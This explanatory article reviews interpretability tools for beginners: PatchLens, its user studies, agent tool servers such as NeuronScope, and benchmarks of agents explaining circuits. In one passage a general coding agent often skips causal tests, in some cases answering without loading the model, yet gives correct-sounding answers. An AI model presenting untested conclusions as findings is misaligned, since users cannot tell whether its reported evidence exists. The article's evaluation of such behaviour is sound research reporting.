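Finding a prompt that separates two explanations takes practice in designing experiments, which many users of a browser tool won't have. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a browser tool for such users and a test of what they did with it. The tool works with models from GPT-2 up to Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers. The models run on a shared research service, so the user needs only a web browser.

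### A guess at every layer

PatchLens displays a prompt as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the token the model would predict next if it stopped at that layer. The grid uses the logit lens, a method published in 2020 by a blogger writing as nostalgebraist.

A model normally turns only its final residual stream into scores for the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same last steps to the residual stream at an earlier layer. With $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$,

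$$p_t^{(\ell)}=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_t^{(\ell)})\big)$$

where LN is the model's final layer normalisation and $W_U$ contains the fixed vector of every token. LM-Debugger's translation into vocabulary does something similar for the output of one neuron. The logit lens does it for everything the model has written at that position so far.

In the Mary sentence, the lens probably wouldn't show what the model computes at the second "John". The cells in that row show what might come after "John", so they don't necessarily show that the name has appeared before.

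In early layers, the lens often gives words that seem unrelated to the answer. Newer versions are meant to improve the readings, but somebody has to fit them to each model first. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), announced one of these, the Jacobian lens, in July and a better version in October. Lincroft and colleagues kept the original lens because it works on any model without extra training.

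### Dragging a cell from one prompt to another

To patch an activation, the user enters two similar prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the same unfinished sentence about the Colosseum. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct completes the second with "Rome". The user then drags the layer-20 cell at "Tower" onto the last piece of "Colosseum" in the same layer. A third grid shows the new run, in which the model answers "Paris".

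The top word in the dragged cell was "France", and "Paris" ranked third. The displayed word is therefore an imperfect guide to what later layers use from a cell.

Each cell combines the output of every head and MLP that has written to that position. PatchLens can show that the position carries information about Paris, but not which component put it there. The user also patches one cell in one pair of prompts at a time, while researchers usually repeat the test over many layers, positions and pairs. PatchLens is therefore useful for learning about patching, but not for assembling a circuit.

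### Interesting examples, but no conclusions

Before building the tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students followed a tutorial on the logit lens in a Python notebook and then explored a question of their own. Ten finished, and nine of them found signs of something interesting.

One student looked for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student didn't know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this one example. That would require testing many occupations, testing versions with the genders reversed, and deciding in advance what would count as a stereotype. Another student made so many variants of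 a prompt that there were too many graphs to look at.

Lincroft and colleagues concluded that the main barrier was designing the experiment. The workshop results don't fully separate this from the difficulty of coding, because the students also had to work through Python. In the group's later studies, users didn't need to code but still depended heavily on guidance.

In a pilot, ten other philosophy students spent two hours with the first version of PatchLens and a worksheet. They couldn't find their way around without outside help, and they asked for more detailed steps. Nine of them filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average was 51.9, well below the benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. (Two students lost confidence in the tool after a stray space at the end of a prompt gave misleading output, a bug that the team then fixed.)

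The finished version includes guided activities, with prompts that the activity's author has already checked. This makes a beginner's first experiment much more likely to work, but mostly because the beginner doesn't have to design it.

### Sixty-one beginners

For the main study, the team recruited 61 people online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a popular teaching tool. The teaching tool runs GPT-2 in the browser and shows how data flows through the model. Users can enter their own text, open each part to see the mathematics, and change how randomly the model picks the next token. The tool has had more than 490,000 users. In a study with 90 participants, it improved beginners' understanding more than a blog post or a video did.

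| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average knowledge score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Extended one of the tool's own examples | 18 of 32 | 14 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mentioned trouble using the interface | 34% | 10% |
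| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |

The knowledge test was inconclusive. Transformer Explainer users got 1.22 more questions right on average than PatchLens users, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 more to 0.34 fewer. The study could reliably detect only a difference of about 2.2 questions or more. A sizeable advantage for Transformer Explainer is possible, but a large one for PatchLens is unlikely. One question depended on the term "weights", which only Transformer Explainer taught, and leaving that question out reduces the gap to 0.91. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the study doesn't measure how much anyone learned.

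The test also had little to do with circuits. Its questions were about how chatbots produce text, such as why one might cite a court case that doesn't exist. A separate question asked participants whether they could explain why a model gave one response rather than another, which is what circuit-finding tools are meant to help explain. This measured their confidence, not their ability. Confidence rose for more PatchLens users, but the difference between the groups was too uncertain to support a conclusion (odds ratio 1.56, interval 0.57 to 4.30).

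The clearest difference was that PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Some of this is probably due to the instructions, because each unit of the PatchLens tutorial suggested that users try their own prompts. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded, and nine of its users never ran another.

Many of the new prompts copied the form of a tutorial example. In one example, the user claims to have named a favorite color earlier and leaves the model to fill it in. The model can only guess, because it sees nothing beyond the prompt itself. Three people wrote their own versions, including one about a favorite pet and one about their mother's name. Fourteen wrote their own arithmetic patterns. Another participant wrote a prompt in which cats are made up of small mice, for the model to complete with what dogs are made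 up of.

People without a research background can evidently come up with prompts once they have a pattern to follow. But the type of experiment came from the tutorial, and no one in the study was asked to design one without help, so we don't know how many could have.

PatchLens users also reported less mental effort. In a random pairing of one person from each group, the chance that the PatchLens user reported less effort was 38 percentage points higher than the chance that they reported more (interval 12 to 61). Their complaints were mostly about the controls. One user spent a long time dragging cells and didn't think it had ever worked. The average usability score was 59.1, still below the benchmark.

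### Trusting the display too much

PatchLens users answered 57% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 67% for Transformer Explainer users, yet the two groups rated their own understanding about equally. After rescaling the ratings to match the test scores, Lincroft and colleagues found that PatchLens users overestimated themselves on six of nine topics, while Transformer Explainer users did so on one. These differences weren't tested statistically, but they are concerning because professionals also read too much into interpretability displays.

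*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) examines how data scientists use InterpretML and SHAP, two tools for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. It reports on observations of 11 data scientists and a survey of 197. The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several studies with similar findings among practitioners and the general public.

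This evidence comes from other kinds of explanation, mostly those that show how much each input contributed to a prediction. Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that the results on trust are also mixed, since explanations helped people trust models more appropriately in some studies. Still, a ranked table of neurons looks as precise as a chart of inputs, and its limits are harder for a beginner to guess.

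Plain-language explanations might help. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) uses a second AI model to describe circuit graphs and other displays in words. Eighteen computer science undergraduates answered three multiple-choice questions about each of three displays. Novices scored 95% and the most experienced users scored 100%. Scores this high may mean that the questions were easy, and no group saw the displays without the explanations. Between 96% and 98% of the statements about circuits passed an automatic check against the graph data, but these descriptions are of little use if the graph itself misrepresents the model.

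### Asking an AI agent to run the experiment

Another way to avoid writing code is to have an AI agent do the work. The user connects an assistant such as Claude to a tool server, a program whose functions the agent can call, and types a request in ordinary language. Glama's *NeuronScope MCP Server*, a page in a directory of such servers, describes one for inspecting language models. (It has no apparent connection with the labelling method of the same name.) The agent can call four functions:

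- **Trace** ranks heads by their direct effect on the predicted token's score, and neurons by how active they are.
- **Activations** gives summary statistics for every layer.
- **Patch** sets one layer's attention output, MLP output or residual stream to zero. This is ablation, despite the name.
- **Circuit** ranks heads and neurons, then zeroes the top ones separately to measure their effects.

For "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Japan is", GPT-2 small predicts "Tokyo", and the trace ranks head 9.8 first, with a direct effect of 4.07. The server doesn't use a distractor, so this head may promote capital cities in general or Tokyo in particular.

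The circuit function would do worse on the Mary sentence because it chooses candidates by direct effect, so it would miss the heads that detect the repetition at the second "John". Zeroing heads one at a time also tends to miss backup heads. The software includes a warning about the method with every result, but the user sees it only if the agent passes it on.

NeuronScope had one star on GitHub in August 2026, so it isn't well established. chrishayuk's *chuk-mcp-lazarus* is a similar server that can also steer a model's text. Neither project reports how often an agent using it reaches the right conclusion, but researchers have tested other agents on similar work.

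### How reliable the agents are

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small transformers whose circuits were already known. An agent had to observe each of the 163 components, propose a role for it, test that idea and choose one of five categories. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right category 79% of the time. Always choosing the most common category would have been right 44% of the time.

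The agents usually proposed ideas that fitted their observations, but were less reliable at testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without the prescribed steps. It ran a causal test in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and inferred the answer from examples without loading the model in four. It still described the overall task correctly as often as the structured agent did. A user therefore can't tell from a correct-sounding answer whether the agent tested anything, and would need to see the interventions and their results.

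The agents varied even more on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Human raters judged eight of ten descriptions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to be correct, six from GPT-5.4 and one from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often treated a logit lens reading as proof that a component caused the answer, a mistake a beginner might also make with the PatchLens grid.

Published circuits make poor tests because a model may remember the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* checked for this by scrambling an agent's tool results. On the Mary task, the agent's accuracy fell substantially only when more than about 70% of each result was noise. The agent was therefore using the evidence to some extent, but its resistance to moderate noise could come from either memory or good inference. Across six published circuits, letting the agent choose its own experiments gave no consistent improvement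 over giving the model a fixed set of results.

More recent agents still have trouble with causal effects. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts among 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents wrote their own test sentences, including near misses such as English text about Portuguese. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 at picking features that respond to the concept but not to similar text, close to the 98.9 for features that experts chose. But when the researchers strengthened the chosen features to push the model's text towards the concept, the best score was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

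Specialised software may help. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an agent system that attempted to reproduce 16 interpretability papers. Human and AI judges rated its work about 9% to 13% more reliable than Claude Code's. These ratings only compare the two systems, so a user can't learn from them how often to trust either one.

### Experiments that someone else can rerun

An agent may choose different steps each time, even if every function it calls is deterministic. In *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), the researcher instead writes the experiment in Python as a fixed list of steps, called a pipeline. A typical pipeline loads prompts, records activations, estimates which components matter, changes some of them and measures the result. Each step lists its inputs and outputs, and the software checks that the inputs exist before running it. Another person can then repeat the experiment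 or change a single step.

The team used Murano to repeat parts of the work on the Mary circuit. They found that the same three name movers supported the right name most strongly and the same two heads worked most strongly against it. Other findings were less clear. When the team changed the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the logit difference fell for heads 9.9 and 10.0 but rose slightly for 9.6. Replacing the outputs of all three name movers with averages barely changed the logit difference, which went from 3.48 to 3.52, whereas Wang and colleagues had seen a 5% fall in their own knockout.

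Murano lets people who can code make such comparisons with less code. The sweep over heads took 17 statements, compared with 35 using an existing library directly, but the team didn't test whether people find Murano easier to use. A pipeline also doesn't make an experiment well designed. The team used fixed prompts and didn't systematically try others, so an exact rerun would repeat any weakness in the choice of prompts. A sensible compromise for someone who doesn't code may be to have an agent write the pipeline and then rerun the same steps on new prompts to get new evidence.
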